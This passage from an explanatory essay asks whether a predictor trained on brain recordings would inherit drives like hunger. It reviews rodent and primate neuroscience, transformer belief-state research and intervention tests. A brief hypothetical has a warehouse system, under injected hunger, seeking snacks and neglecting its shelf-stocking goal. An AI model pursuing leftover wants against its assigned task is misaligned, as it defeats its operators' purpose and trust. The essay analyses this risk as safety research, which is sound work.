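Activity before the odour also returned toward its pre-satiety pattern, though less completely. During stimulation, firing rose in 67 per cent of the neurons whose firing had fallen as the mouse became sated, and fell in 71 per cent of those whose firing had risen. Random changes would have reversed about half of each group, so the shift was real, but nearly a third of the neurons did not reverse.

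Stimulation returned the state score only to its level near the end of natural thirst, just before the mice gave up. This could reflect mild thirst in every region or strong thirst in only some. To distinguish these, the team trained decoders on naturally thirsty and sated trials and applied them to the stimulated ones. Activity in the OFC, the secondary motor cortex and the agranular part of the insular cortex resembled that of very thirsty mice. Activity in the prelimbic, infralimbic and retrosplenial cortex still resembled that of sated mice, even as the stimulated mice licked for water.

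Each of those six results comes from only one to three recordings, too few for a reliable map. Allen and colleagues suggest that the regions where activity still looked sated may have access to a memory of recent drinking, or to signals from the body that normally stop an animal from drinking. If so, the artificial drive restored the behaviour but left some evidence in the brain that the mouse had already had enough.

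### Switching hunger on

Hunger has a similar switch in *AgRP neurons*, cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal lacks food. In *Homeostatic circuits selectively gate food cue responses in insular cortex*, Livneh, Ramesh and colleagues (2017) used a tiny prism to watch single cells in the insular cortex, a region that receives signals from the body, while mice looked at visual cues. According to Lab Manager's *Scientists Reveal a Key Link between Brain Circuits Governing Hunger and Cravings*, the cells' response to food cues disappeared once the mice were full. When the researchers switched on AgRP neurons in full mice, the animals sought food again, and the pattern of responses across the cells returned to the one seen in hungry mice.

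Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine neurons also respond to artificial hunger, in a preprint titled *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*. One tone signalled that a mouse could get a food pellet at one port, and another signalled water at a second port. After a night without food, 11 mice completed 68.4 per cent of food trials and 28.8 per cent of water trials. After a night without water, the figures were nearly reversed.

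Most of the recorded dopamine neurons responded to both tones, 72 per cent of them in hungry mice and 62 per cent in thirsty mice, but the response was larger for the tone that matched the animal's need. In hungry mice, the combined signal from many dopamine neurons peaked at 7.58 standard deviations above baseline for the food tone and 4.62 for the water tone. In thirsty mice, it peaked at 8.40 for the water tone and 4.41 for the food tone. Because the same neurons seem to serve both needs, Mamaligas and colleagues think hunger acts upstream of them, on the inputs that carry information about food.

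The team then gave AgRP neurons an artificial receptor so that a drug injection could make well-fed mice hungry. In five such mice, the share of food trials completed rose from 21.9 to 64.8 per cent. The table gives the peak responses of single dopamine neurons, again in standard deviations.

| Condition | Food tone | Water tone |
|---|---|---|
| Well fed | 2.40 | 1.93 |
| Hungry after a night without food | 3.62 | 1.57 |
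| Well fed, AgRP neurons switched on | 6.05 | 1.45 |

Artificial hunger raised the response to food above its level in real hunger and had no measurable effect on the response to water. The size of the excess is less certain, because the preprint's direct comparison gives 13.53 for artificial hunger and 8.8 for real hunger, and the preprint doesn't explain why these figures differ from those in the table. Both sets of figures show a larger response to food in artificial hunger, which suggests that an imposed drive can raise the response to the right target by too much.

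The timing of hunger signals is harder to imitate than their strength. AgRP neurons almost stop firing within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before its first bite. A module that copied their firing exactly would therefore shut off at the start of the meal. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016) shows that mice keep eating because the effect of the firing lasts after the firing stops. The researchers stimulated the neurons in well-fed mice with no food present, then provided food after the stimulation ended. The mice ate almost as much as after a night without food.

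One minute of stimulation was enough to raise intake over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Longer stimulation raised it further, up to a limit at about 30 minutes, along a curve of the form

food eaten = *Y*₀ + (*P* − *Y*₀)(1 − e^(−*Kx*))

where *x* is the length of stimulation, *Y*₀ the amount eaten without it, *P* the maximum and *K* the rate at which the effect builds up. A half-hour gap between stimulation and food reduced the effect only modestly. Chen and colleagues conclude that hunger accumulates in some circuit that AgRP neurons feed, and stays there after the neurons fall silent.

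Stimulating thirst neurons, unlike hunger neurons, increased drinking only while the stimulation lasted. Mice that could drink during stimulation licked 508 times on average, compared with 3 times without it, but an hour of stimulation before the water arrived had no effect on later drinking. An artificial hypothalamus would therefore need a hunger signal whose effect builds up over time and a thirst signal that acts only while it is on.

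Hunger and thirst may also differ in how they feel. *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* (Neuroscience News) describes research on thirst neurons in the preoptic area, one step further along the same circuit. Mice drank more and worked harder for water as the researchers raised the rate of stimulation, but they also pressed a lever just to pause it. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that AgRP activity was rewarding. Siemian (2021) cautions that such experiments reveal more about how these neurons affect reward than about hunger, a subjective experience that researchers can only infer in rodents.

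### The drive and the body can disagree

A second experiment on the insular cortex complicates the first. *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex* (Livneh, Sugden and colleagues, 2020) examined the cells' ongoing activity as well as their brief responses to cues. In a mouse short of food or water, this ongoing activity had a distinctive pattern, which gradually changed to the pattern of a sated mouse as the animal ate or drank. The shift followed the body's slow return to balance rather than changes in behaviour, and took hours according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers demonstrate how the brain assesses and predicts physiological states* (2020).

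Livneh's team then switched on hunger or thirst neurons in sated mice. The mice again sought food or water in response to cues for it, but the ongoing activity in their insular cortex still had the pattern of a sated animal. The team found that the slow changes in that pattern did not depend on the hunger and thirst neurons.

In an ordinary hungry mouse, the hunger neurons are active, the animal looks for food, and the insular cortex shows its hungry pattern. Artificially stimulating the hunger neurons also makes a mouse look for food, but the hungry pattern is missing from its insular cortex, where the recorded activity follows the state of the body instead of the artificial drive.

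In naturally hungry mice, a food cue briefly moved insular activity towards the pattern of a full mouse, which may reflect a prediction of the body's state after the meal. Artificially hungry mice already had that pattern, and the cue moved their activity further in the same direction, beyond its level in a sated mouse. The cue's effect added to the existing pattern, producing a brain state that might not occur in a mouse with natural needs. A predictor trained only on natural recordings might therefore have no example of it.

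Livneh and colleagues think the region combines signals from the body with input from the amygdala about upcoming food or water, and that hypothalamic hunger and thirst neurons control whether the amygdala input gets through. On this account, the region predicts the body's future state. Livneh and Andermann offer the same account to reconcile several findings about the region and to guide further work.

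The prediction itself seems to affect the body. In a preprint, *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis*, Litvak, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a burst of insular activity just before a meal, which the body needs in order to release insulin in preparation for food. In a brain model with no pancreas, the burst would have nothing to regulate, but the model might still have learned to produce it and to predict the bodily changes that usually follow.

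Allen's and Livneh's recordings appear to conflict. During artificial thirst, Allen and colleagues' decoders found that activity in the agranular insular cortex resembled that of a thirsty mouse, while Livneh and colleagues found that insular activity still resembled that of a sated one. The two teams may have sampled different parts of the region, and Allen and colleagues had only two recordings there. The teams also used different standards for satiety. Allen and colleagues defined a sated mouse as one that had stopped responding to the water odour, so their decoder could have learned to detect readiness to work for water. Livneh and colleagues separated the return to bodily balance from changes in behaviour, and found that ongoing activity tracked the return to balance.

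That difference matters when looking for thirst inside a predictor. A probe trained to tell licking mice from idle ones might indicate that an artificial drive had fully replaced the natural state, while one trained on blood chemistry might indicate no change, and both results could be correct.

### How far the results carry over to people

All the experiments that switched on hunger or thirst neurons used mice, and Rolls doubts that rodents are a good model for food reward in people. In macaques, neurons in the primary taste cortex (in the insula and adjoining frontal cortex) respond to a taste just as strongly after the animal has eaten its fill. Satiety first changes taste responses at a later stage of the pathway, in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). In rodents, reward value appears earlier in the pathway, and rodents may have no counterpart to much of the primate OFC.

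His objection concerns responses to taste, though, while Livneh's result concerns slow activity that reflects the state of the body. Human scans give some reason to expect such activity in people too. *The Effects of Overfeeding on the Neuronal Response to Visual Food Cues* cites studies in which fasting raised blood flow in the insula and strengthened its response to pictures of food, while satiation lowered blood flow there. Its own results suggest that in people who used to be obese, the insula's response does not "turn off" as it normally would after overeating. A predictor trained on their scans would learn a different relation between meals and appetite.

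According to *Gating of visual processing by physiological need* (Burgess, Livneh and colleagues, 2017), human imaging studies consistently find that hunger strengthens responses to pictures of food in the amygdala and association cortex. *From Thirst to Satiety* reports that activity in the front of the mid-cingulate cortex and the right posterior insula follows the falling value of water as people drink.

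Food preferences can show up in brain recordings even when no food is present. Rolls reports that in people resting in a scanner, liking for sweet foods is related to how closely the OFC's activity is coupled with that of action-related regions such as the anterior cingulate cortex. Removing meals and snacks from the recordings would therefore not be enough to keep appetite out of a predictor. Researchers would do better to note when each person last ate and drank, so they could at least check what the predictor had learned about appetite.

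All of these human studies changed hunger by fasting or feeding people, not by acting directly on the brain. Fasting and feeding change the body and the drive together, so the studies cannot show whether the drive can change independently of the body's state in people, as it can in mice.

### No imposed drive was new to the animal

Every artificial drive in these experiments was one the animal already had. The mice had been getting hungry and thirsty all their lives. Allen's mice learned what the odours meant while they were short of water, and Mamaligas's mice learned the tones while short of both food and water. By the time the researchers stimulated the neurons, evolution and weeks of training had already shaped how the rest of the brain responded to them.

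The light stimulation also worked through the brain's existing hunger circuits. Chen and colleagues found that AgRP neurons send strong connections to three nearby areas, and that stimulating the connections to any one of them was enough to make a full mouse eat and press levers for food. The mice ate voraciously on the first trial, without having to learn to respond to the artificial signal.

No such circuits would exist for the warehouse company's drive to keep shelves stocked. A predictor trained on shoppers and office workers might connect hunger with wanting chocolate, but it would not connect an empty shelf with a feeling of need. Engineers would have to create that connection, and success with artificial thirst would be little evidence that it would work. Animals feeling a bodily need for the first time are a closer comparison, though even they may have inherited circuits that prepare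 them for it.

Familiar drives could still be a useful first test of a hybrid. Stanford University's *Brain-wide Thirst Data* provides Allen's recordings on request, as 41.5 gigabytes of firing rates in 10-millisecond steps along with the animals' behaviour. A team could train a predictor on naturally thirsty and sated mice, attach an artificial thirst signal and compare the predictions with what happened when Allen and colleagues turned on the light. If the model predicted licking for water but also predicted that every region would switch to the thirsty pattern, it would match the mice's behaviour but not their brain activity. If it failed to predict even the licking, there would be little reason to trust its predictions for a drive that no mouse has ever had.

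## What would a predictor learn from these signals, and what would it miss?

A predictor could learn to track hunger without labels showing which people were hungry. Training adjusts it to reduce its *prediction loss*, a measure of how far its forecasts are from what happened next. Hunger affects what happens next, so tracking it lowers the loss.

### Guessing hunger from two responses

In an invented example, a site in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) responds strongly to a picture of food with probability 0.8 when a person is hungry and 0.3 when she is sated. Half the recordings come from hungry people and half from sated people, and nobody eats during a recording. Before the first picture, the best forecast for a strong response is a probability of 0.55, the average of the two.

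Now the site responds strongly to the first two pictures. The probability of this is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a hungry person and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for a sated one. Hunger and satiety were equally likely at the start, so the probability that this person is hungry is now

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.09) = 0.88

and the forecast of a third strong response rises to

(0.88 × 0.8) + (0.12 × 0.3) = 0.74

Two weak responses would instead have lowered the probability of hunger to 0.08 and the forecast to 0.34.

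A predictor that ignored the earlier responses would forecast 0.55 every time. A common prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. After two strong responses, the average loss on the next picture is 0.65 for a predictor that ignores them and 0.57 for one that uses them. Training changes the network to lower the loss, so it pushes the network towards using the earlier responses, even though nobody has labelled any recording "hungry".

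Hunger is a *latent state* in this example, a variable that the model never measures directly but infers because it improves prediction. The network need not represent hunger as such, because a running count of strong and weak responses contains the same information and would forecast this site just as well. A more general estimate of hunger helps when the network must also forecast activity in the insula and whether the person stops outside a bakery, since it could use the same estimate for all three. But if the people in the recordings were usually tired when they were hungry, the estimate would probably mix hunger with tiredness.

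### What trained networks do with hidden states

The example illustrates a general result in the theory of prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) formally defines a *belief state* as a summary of the past that supports forecasts as good as those from the full record. When hidden conditions generate the data, the probabilities of those conditions form such a summary. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) divides optimal prediction into working out how probable each hidden condition is and knowing what each condition tends to produce. With brain recordings, a predictor would estimate how likely the person is to be hungry and learn what brain activity hunger tends to produce.

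Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether real networks form such summaries. The rule for updating a belief after seeing a new symbol *x* is

new belief = *ηT*ₓ / (sum of the entries of *ηT*ₓ)

where *η* is the current list of probabilities and *T*ₓ is a table. For each hidden state, the table gives the probability of producing *x* and moving to each possible next state. In the hunger example, the list starts at (0.5, 0.5). A strong response multiplies it to (0.40, 0.15), and dividing by the sum gives (0.73, 0.27). After a second strong response it is (0.88, 0.12).

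Shai's team trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict symbols generated by an artificial process with three hidden states. The network received only the symbols. The researchers then used weighted sums of the network's internal activity to estimate an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state. When plotted, the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal, and the same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional activity. It emerged gradually during training and still appeared when the team fitted the weights on only 20 per cent of the data and checked them on the rest.

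Another experiment is more relevant to appetite because it used hidden conditions that often make no difference to the next symbol but matter later. The process had 36 distinct belief states, many of which gave the same forecast for the next symbol. A network that kept only what it needed for that forecast would have merged them, but the distances between this network's internal states matched the distances between ideal beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) much better than the distances between next-symbol forecasts (*R*² = 0.31). Similarly, hunger may change little about the next second of someone reading in an office, but a lot about what she does when a colleague mentions lunch. The result suggests that a predictor trained only to forecast the next moment could still keep track of her hunger while she reads.

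*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same kind of structure in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when the data come from several independent hidden parts, networks represent each part separately, even if they have room to represent every combination. A predictor might therefore represent hunger separately from thirst and boredom, which would make hunger easier for engineers to find. But people's needs are not independent, and recordings made just before lunch would reflect several at once.

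The artificial processes were also much simpler than brains. Shai's network received every symbol the process produced, while an electrode records only a tiny part of a brain's activity. An ideal predictor would track every hidden condition that matters to its forecasts, but a real one has limited data and capacity. It would track hunger only if that reduced the loss enough relative to everything else it could learn, such as movement and vision.

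### Inferring an input that nobody measured

Neuroscientists already use networks that infer hidden causes from recordings. The best-known is LFADS (Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems), which treats a stretch of neural activity as the output of a *generator*, a network that starts from an initial condition and then runs by itself. The recorded area also receives outside signals, so a second network, the *controller*, can feed inputs into the generator. According to *LFADS* (2016), the controller is meant to produce an input only when the generator cannot account for the data without one.

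A need could therefore enter an LFADS model in two ways. If a mouse is thirsty before a trial begins, its thirst could become part of the initial condition, much as Allen and colleagues describe thirst in the mouse brain. A quicker change, such as the first mouthful of water, could appear as an inferred input. *BrainWideBench* (2026), which includes LFADS in its comparison of models, explains that training encourages these inputs to change smoothly over time. That would suit a need that builds up gradually. But the model does not identify the source of an inferred input, and the same input might come from the stomach, an unrecorded part of the brain or a noise in the corridor.

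*BRAID* (2025), which presents a different model of neural activity and behaviour, points out that LFADS infers its inputs at each moment from the whole trial, including what happened later. If a mouse drank at the end of a trial, LFADS can use that to infer that it was thirsty at the start. A predictor in a rollout would have no later recording, so it would have to estimate thirst from the past alone, and much of that past would be its own output.

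Newer methods divide latent variables by brain region. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) classifies components shared by several regions as communication between them, and components private to one region as local computation. Thirst affected every region that Allen's team recorded, so it would probably appear as communication, even though it originates in the body.

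A predictor might identify the neurons that hunger affects without learning how hunger reaches them. In *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals*, Kodama and Loparo (2025) studied this with a simulated circuit of 300 neurons, three of which had unusually strong connections to many others. They trained Neuroformer, a transformer that predicts which neuron will fire next and when, on about a million spikes. They then used its attention, the weight it gave to each earlier spike, to estimate the connections between the neurons.

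The estimate matched the true connections poorly, with a squared rank correlation of 0.132, but was much better at showing which neurons received similar inputs, at 0.670. A simpler statistical model scored 0.164 and 0.636, so the pattern was not specific to the transformer. Attention may not reveal everything a network has learned, and the circuit was only a simulation. Still, like those strongly connected neurons, a need drives many cells at once. A predictor could learn that certain neurons change together when a person is hungry and still get the pathway badly wrong.

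### Needs, values and habits

What a predictor learns about motivation could take three forms. Training it on brain recordings of the woman who buys chocolate from the vending machine after missing lunch could produce any of them.

An *inferred need state* is the predictor's current estimate of what the person lacks. The estimated need for food rises as signs of a missed lunch accumulate and should fall after the person eats.

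A *mapping from cues to value* links what she sees to how much it is worth to her, so when she sees the wrapper, the predictor forecasts strong activity in the OFC. The mapping may account for her need state and give chocolate a lower value after a meal. Otherwise, the predictor has a *cached value*, a stored estimate that it uses without recalculating it from her current needs.

An *action tendency* links a situation directly to a movement. The predictor may have learned that people standing at this machine at four o'clock press the third button, without estimating how hungry they are or how good chocolate is. If Hayden and Niv are right that brains often store preferences for actions without storing values, the recordings would contain many such tendencies.

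If the woman always visits the machine hungry and always presses the same button, these possibilities all give the same forecast, so the prediction loss is the same for each. Recordings made after lunch would show whether the predictor needs to estimate hunger. Recordings made at a machine with the chocolate behind a different button would show whether it had learned about the chocolate or the button. Without that variety, what the network learns depends on which regularity is easiest to learn, and it might learn a mixture.

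The forms also differ in how long they last. A need estimate is part of the network's activity, which changes from moment to moment, while cached values and action tendencies are stored in its *weights*, the connection strengths set by training. If the warehouse company started each rollout with brain activity from someone who had just eaten, this might remove the hunger for a while, but the weights would still contain a high value for chocolate and a habit of pressing the third button. They would also contain the rule by which hunger returns, so the system might be hungry again after a few simulated hours.

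### A network with human neurons as its teacher

Researchers have already used recordings from the OFC and cingulate cortex to train an artificial network, though not to predict the brain. Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, used human brain activity to help networks learn other tasks. Each network had two goals, combined in one loss:

total loss = (1 − *α*) × task loss + *α* × transfer loss

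The task loss measures errors on the task, and the transfer loss measures how much the network's internal representations differ from those in the brain recordings. The constant *α* sets how much weight the brain data get, so at *α* = 0 the network learns from the task alone.

Six epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains watched a sequence of pictures and had to accept the current target and reject everything else. After each correct acceptance, the target switched to another picture. Over 17 sessions, the team recorded 371 neurons, including 202 in the hippocampus, 134 in the cingulate cortex and 31 in the orbitofrontal cortex. They compressed the activity to seven dimensions and trained a small recurrent network on the 6,800 steps the patients had seen. They then tested it on 26,000 new steps generated by computer.

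With *α* at 0.02, the network was right on 98.7 per cent of test steps, compared with 96.7 per cent without brain data, so the brain data cut its errors by more than half. Every non-zero *α* the team tried made the network learn faster. When the researchers replaced the brain data with random noise, the network did worse than with no transfer.

A second experiment used scalp recordings from nine healthy people driving a car in virtual reality. The network had to compress and reconstruct pictures of streets. Its average error fell from 0.080 without brain data to 0.071 with *α* at 0.1. The team excluded 5 of 110 training runs because their errors grew out of control.

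The drivers knew that each collision would take money off a bonus displayed on the car's dashboard. Their recordings may therefore have reflected worry about losing money as well as information about streets, and the transfer loss could not separate the two. Aquino and colleagues say that nobody has yet determined which parts of the information transfer, and that the brain data could include biases specific to the task. They also accept that some of the benefit might come from the brain data acting as structured noise, which can stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely.

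Brain2Model is good evidence that brain recordings, even from a few hundred neurons, can change what a network learns. It is weak evidence about residual motivation, because it did not test the trained networks for wants. One network accepted or rejected pictures and the other redrew streets, so neither had much opportunity to act on a want.

### Always thirsty, or always in hospital

The Brain2Model patients were in hospital so that doctors could monitor their seizures before surgery. Most recordings of single neurons in people come from patients like them. Mice that work for water are usually thirsty. In both cases, the conditions that make recording possible also limit the range of needs in the data.

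Suppose the invented OFC site responds weakly twice in a row in a sated person. The table shows how a predictor's best forecast depends on how many of its training recordings came from hungry people.

| Share of recordings from hungry people | Forecast before any response | Probability of hunger after two weak responses | Forecast of a strong response after two weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
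| 95% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The correct figure for a sated person is 0.30. A predictor trained on a balanced sample gets close to it after two responses. A predictor trained mostly on hungry people still estimates that she is probably hungry, and needs more evidence to change that estimate. If everyone in the sample was hungry, no number of weak responses would change the forecast, because the training data contained no other condition.

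A need that stays constant throughout the recordings is harder to find in the predictor than one that varies. Engineers usually look for a variable inside a network by comparing its activity in two conditions, such as hungry and sated. If the predictor has only modelled thirsty mice, it may have no internal variable for thirst, only thousands of weights that suit a thirsty brain. Something similar could happen with the anxiety or boredom of a hospital stay. A company that built a warehouse system from hospital recordings might mistake traits of patients awaiting surgery for general features of human thought. Recording people before and after meals, and at home as well as in hospital, would put more needs into the predictor but make each one easier to identify.

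A predictor would miss some wants entirely because nothing brought them up during the recording period. Byrnes gives the example of a kiss in fourth grade. If a person never recalls it during the recordings, a model trained on them has no way to learn of it. The same must hold for a wish to live by the sea or a dread of dogs, unless it affects something else that the recordings capture.

### The body that the recordings leave out

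Byrnes also raised a more basic objection in a forum reply to someone who proposed emulating a person by training a predictor on recordings. He argued that human motivation depends heavily on signals between the brain and the body, such as those involved in pain, hunger, hormone levels and the narrowing of blood vessels. The proposed system could not measure most of these signals in either direction. It would probably also miss most of the processing in between, much of which happens in places that are hard to record, such as the insular and cingulate cortex, the brainstem and even the spinal cord.

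Byrnes thinks this matters for safety. Emulating a trustworthy person is attractive partly because the copy should have the same motives and so deserve the same trust. We can't assume this if most of the network's motivational system is guesswork, especially in situations unlike those in its training data.

Byrnes also considered the reply that a network could learn to fill the gaps, and he found it reasonable. GPT-3, an early large language model, had access to only a tiny part of what people take in and produce, and to no brain measurements, but he granted that it had arguably still learned an implicit, imperfect model of how brains process information.

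The animal evidence strengthens this reply, since Allen's team found signs of thirst in every part of the cortex they recorded. A model can also estimate activity in regions that the electrodes missed. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroPaint, a transformer trained on recordings from many mice, each covering a different set of brain areas. During training, the researchers hid up to 60 per cent of the recorded areas at a time and had the model reconstruct them from the rest. They tested it on 20 sessions from the International Brain Laboratory's brain-wide map, and on 40 sessions from a data set in which mice licked left or right according to a remembered sound. The second set included the striatum and two orbital areas. In each session, the team withheld one recorded area throughout training, and NeuroPaint predicted the activity of neurons there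 much better than LFADS did.

The method can only fill in an area that the researchers recorded in some of the animals. Hardly any recordings of single neurons in the human hypothalamus exist, so a model would have little to learn from. The orbital areas may be hard to fill in too. NeuroPaint's estimates for the two orbital areas closely resembled each other but had little in common with those for the other six areas. This is consistent with the orbital areas playing a small part in the task, but it also suggests that activity elsewhere may not always be enough to predict activity in the OFC.

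Traces in the cortex can show that a person is thirsty now, but thirst changes because her blood gets saltier or because she drinks, and a rollout doesn't simulate her blood. The predictor would have to rely on how thirst usually changes in its recordings. This might work for an ordinary afternoon but fail on a hot day, or in a warehouse system that never drinks.

Byrnes's objection is therefore a convincing reason to doubt that a predictor would be a faithful copy, but it does not show that the predictor would be free of human wants. Those wants may be harder to manage if the copy is imperfect. For example, a predictor could learn enough about hunger to forecast a trip to the vending machine but too little about digestion to forecast when the hunger should stop.

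### Why passive recordings cannot settle the effect of a new drive

Even complete recordings would leave open how the predictor responds to a signal that was never present in them. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, explain the problem with a very simple system. Its state *x* tends to settle at one of two values, like a ball in one of two valleys, and changes according to

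rate of change of *x* = −(*ax*³ − *cx* − *d*) + *bu* + noise

The constants *a*, *c* and *d* set the shape of the valleys. The input *u* is a push from outside, and the *input gain* *b* sets how strongly the system responds to it. Without a push, *u* is zero and so is *bu*, whatever the value of *b*. Two systems that differ only in gain then behave in statistically identical ways, so no amount of passive recording can distinguish them.

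The simulated systems had gains (*b*) between 0.60 and 1.45. With *a* and *c* set to 1 and *d* to 0, the ridge between the valleys disappears once *bu* exceeds about 0.38. An input (*u*) of 0.4 gives a *bu* of 0.24 in the least sensitive system and 0.58 in the most sensitive. The same input therefore removes the ridge only in the most sensitive of these two systems, although their passive recordings looked alike.

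García Alanis and colleagues generated 60 such systems for training and 20 more for testing. They trained two identical networks, one on systems left alone and the other on systems given random pushes. For each test system, they froze the network and adjusted only three numbers describing that system, using 2 to 100 measurements of how the system changed. With two to five measurements, the network trained on pushes predicted a new system's response clearly better. In a detailed example, the other network made nearly the same predictions with a push as without one. Adjusting all of its weights to the new system improved its predictions, but they were still worse than those of the network trained on pushes.

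Pushing a system provides information about the gain and also moves the system into states it would rarely visit by itself. To separate these effects, the team trained one network on the unusual states without any inputs and another on inputs applied in ordinary states. With two measurements per test system, the error in predicting how the pushed systems would change was 3.12 for the network trained on unusual states and 1.61 for the one trained on inputs. The network trained on inputs did better in all five repetitions. Combining inputs with unusual states gave the best results.

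The simulation was a favourable case because its systems had a single variable, which the networks could observe directly, and the researchers gave the networks exact rates of change instead of noisy measurements. García Alanis and colleagues say they did not test whether the result holds for noisy or partly observed brain recordings, and that the size of the advantage is not an estimate of what to expect in real brains. A conventional model that started with the correct form of the equation also caught up after about eight measurements. But recordings cannot reveal a quantity that has no effect on them, and this underlying argument does not depend on the simulation.

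Passive data can still help if researchers have some other reason to link them to the brain's responses to input. García Alanis and colleagues cite a study in which patterns of activity at rest helped explain which brain regions responded more strongly to direct electrical stimulation, but researchers found that link through stimulation experiments.

Unlike an input that is always zero, hunger varies in natural recordings even if nobody measures it, so a predictor can learn its overall effect, the product *bu*. It cannot learn the gain *b* and the hunger level *u* separately, because twice the hunger with half the gain would produce the same recordings. This does not affect its forecasts, but engineers who want to set hunger themselves would not know which value of *u* corresponds to "very hungry".

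Natural recordings also can't separate causes that always change together. A predictor trained on them could easily attribute the slow hunger pattern in a mouse's insular cortex to the mouse's hunger neurons. Livneh's team had to switch those neurons on in sated mice to rule that out.

The warehouse company's drive to keep shelves stocked is the extreme case, because its signal was absent from all the training data. If engineers add an input for it, they also have to set the strengths of the connections from that input to the rest of the network. The drive does nothing if those strengths are zero, and its effects are unpredictable if they are random. Two predictors that score equally well on human recordings could respond to the drive quite differently.

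The engineers could instead send the shelf signal into the part of the network that represents hunger, which already has strong and useful effects on behaviour. The system would then respond to an empty shelf as if it were hungry, and might go to the vending machine instead of the stockroom. To correct this, the engineers would have to train the new connection after attaching the module, using examples of the new drive guiding behaviour, which human recordings cannot provide.

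## Is a model that represents a human drive moved by it?

A waiter can often tell that a customer is hungry and may bring the bread sooner because of it, but he doesn't eat it himself. Likewise, a predictor could accurately estimate a person's hunger without looking for food. Whether it looks for food depends on how the rest of the system uses the estimate.

### A test for control

Engineers could find out by intervening. They would keep the system's input *x* fixed, set the predictor's internal variable for hunger, *h*, first high and then low, and compare how often the system selects an action *a*:

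effect of hunger = P(*a* | *x*, *h* set high) − P(*a* | *x*, *h* set low)

To measure how the hunger variable affects actions, researchers have to set it themselves. If they only compared moments when it happened to be high or low, they would mix the effect of hunger with the effect of whatever made the predictor infer it, such as the sight of a bakery. If setting the variable has no effect on any action in any situation they try, the system contains information about hunger, but that information doesn't affect its actions.

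Suppose the system faces a vending machine and an empty shelf. The predictor gives buying a snack a probability of 0.7 when *h* is high and 0.2 when it is low. In a rollout, the system samples its actions from the predictor's forecast, so raising *h* from low to high makes it buy a snack 50 percentage points more often. No other part of the system could detect the hunger and stop the system from acting on it.

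Now suppose a separate selector chooses the actions and uses the predictor only to forecast their consequences. The warehouse company's selector scores each action by how many shelves end up full. If the engineers raise the predictor's estimate of shoppers' hunger, it forecasts that the snack aisle will empty sooner, and the selector fills that aisle first. The action changes only in the way that the waiter's service changed.

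The engineers therefore also need to check which goal the change serves. If raising hunger makes the system seek food and neglect the shelves, hunger is competing with the drive module. A selector whose only goal is to keep the shelves in order would not do this if its forecasts were accurate. But if the predictor also proposes the actions, hunger could still influence the system's behavior through those proposals.

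### Value signals that drive learning in rats

Neuroscientists face the same question about the brain. An animal can use a value signal to choose between options, or to learn from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it got. In most experiments, the animal learns about the same options it chooses between, so the two uses are hard to separate.

Miller and colleagues separated choosing from learning with a two-step task. A rat first poked its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice port opened the left outcome port on 80 per cent of trials and the right one on 20 per cent, and the other did the reverse. The rat then had to enter whichever outcome port had opened. One outcome port gave water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped without warning. The rat therefore learned which outcome port was more likely to give water,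 but it could choose only between the choice ports.

The rats behaved largely as if they were planning. If *V* is the learned value of an outcome port, the value of a choice port *c* is

*Q*(*c*) = P(left | *c*) *V*(left) + P(right | *c*) *V*(right)

When *V* is 0.8 for the left port and 0.2 for the right, the choice port that usually leads to the left port is worth (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68, and the other is worth 0.32.

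The team recorded 477 units, some of them clusters of several neurons, in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of six rats. When a rat entered an outcome port, the activity of 36 per cent of the units varied with the value of that port. The activity of at most 7 per cent varied with the difference in value between the two choice ports, and that of at most 13 per cent with the value of the chosen port.

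In nine other rats, the researchers used light to silence the OFC. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port made the next choice less consistent with planning, but silencing it between the end of the reward and the next choice had no measurable effect. The details also suggested that the OFC's role was in learning. Silencing it during a reward didn't reduce that reward's influence on the next choice, but did reduce the influence of outcomes from the previous two trials. The researchers then disrupted a computer model of the rats in three ways. Only weakening the role of expected value in learning reproduced this pattern, because in the model that value is a running summary of earlier rewards.

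On this evidence, the value signal in a rat's OFC affects what the rat does later. Engineers who changed a predictor's hunger variable and looked only at the next action could miss a similar delayed effect, so they would need to run a longer rollout.

A predictor might not preserve the difference between learning and choosing, either. The value of an outcome port is correlated with the rat's next choice, and a network that predicts behaviour from brain activity, as Mitelut's would, could rely on that correlation. The OFC signal would then drive the model's choices even though it hadn't driven the rat's.

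### Value signals that drive choice in monkeys

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa came to a different view of the OFC in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*. Two monkeys saw two offers of juice one after the other and then chose between them. On half of the trials with a real choice, the team passed a very weak current of 5 to 15 microamps through the OFC, during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. They described the choices with a curve:

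P(choose B) = Φ( *a*₀ + *a*₁ log(*q*_B / *q*_A) + order effect )

Here *q*_A and *q*_B are the amounts of the two juices, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The ratio at which the monkey is indifferent, e^(−*a*₀/*a*₁), is the relative value of the juices. The steepness of the curve, *a*₁, measures how consistently the monkey chooses.

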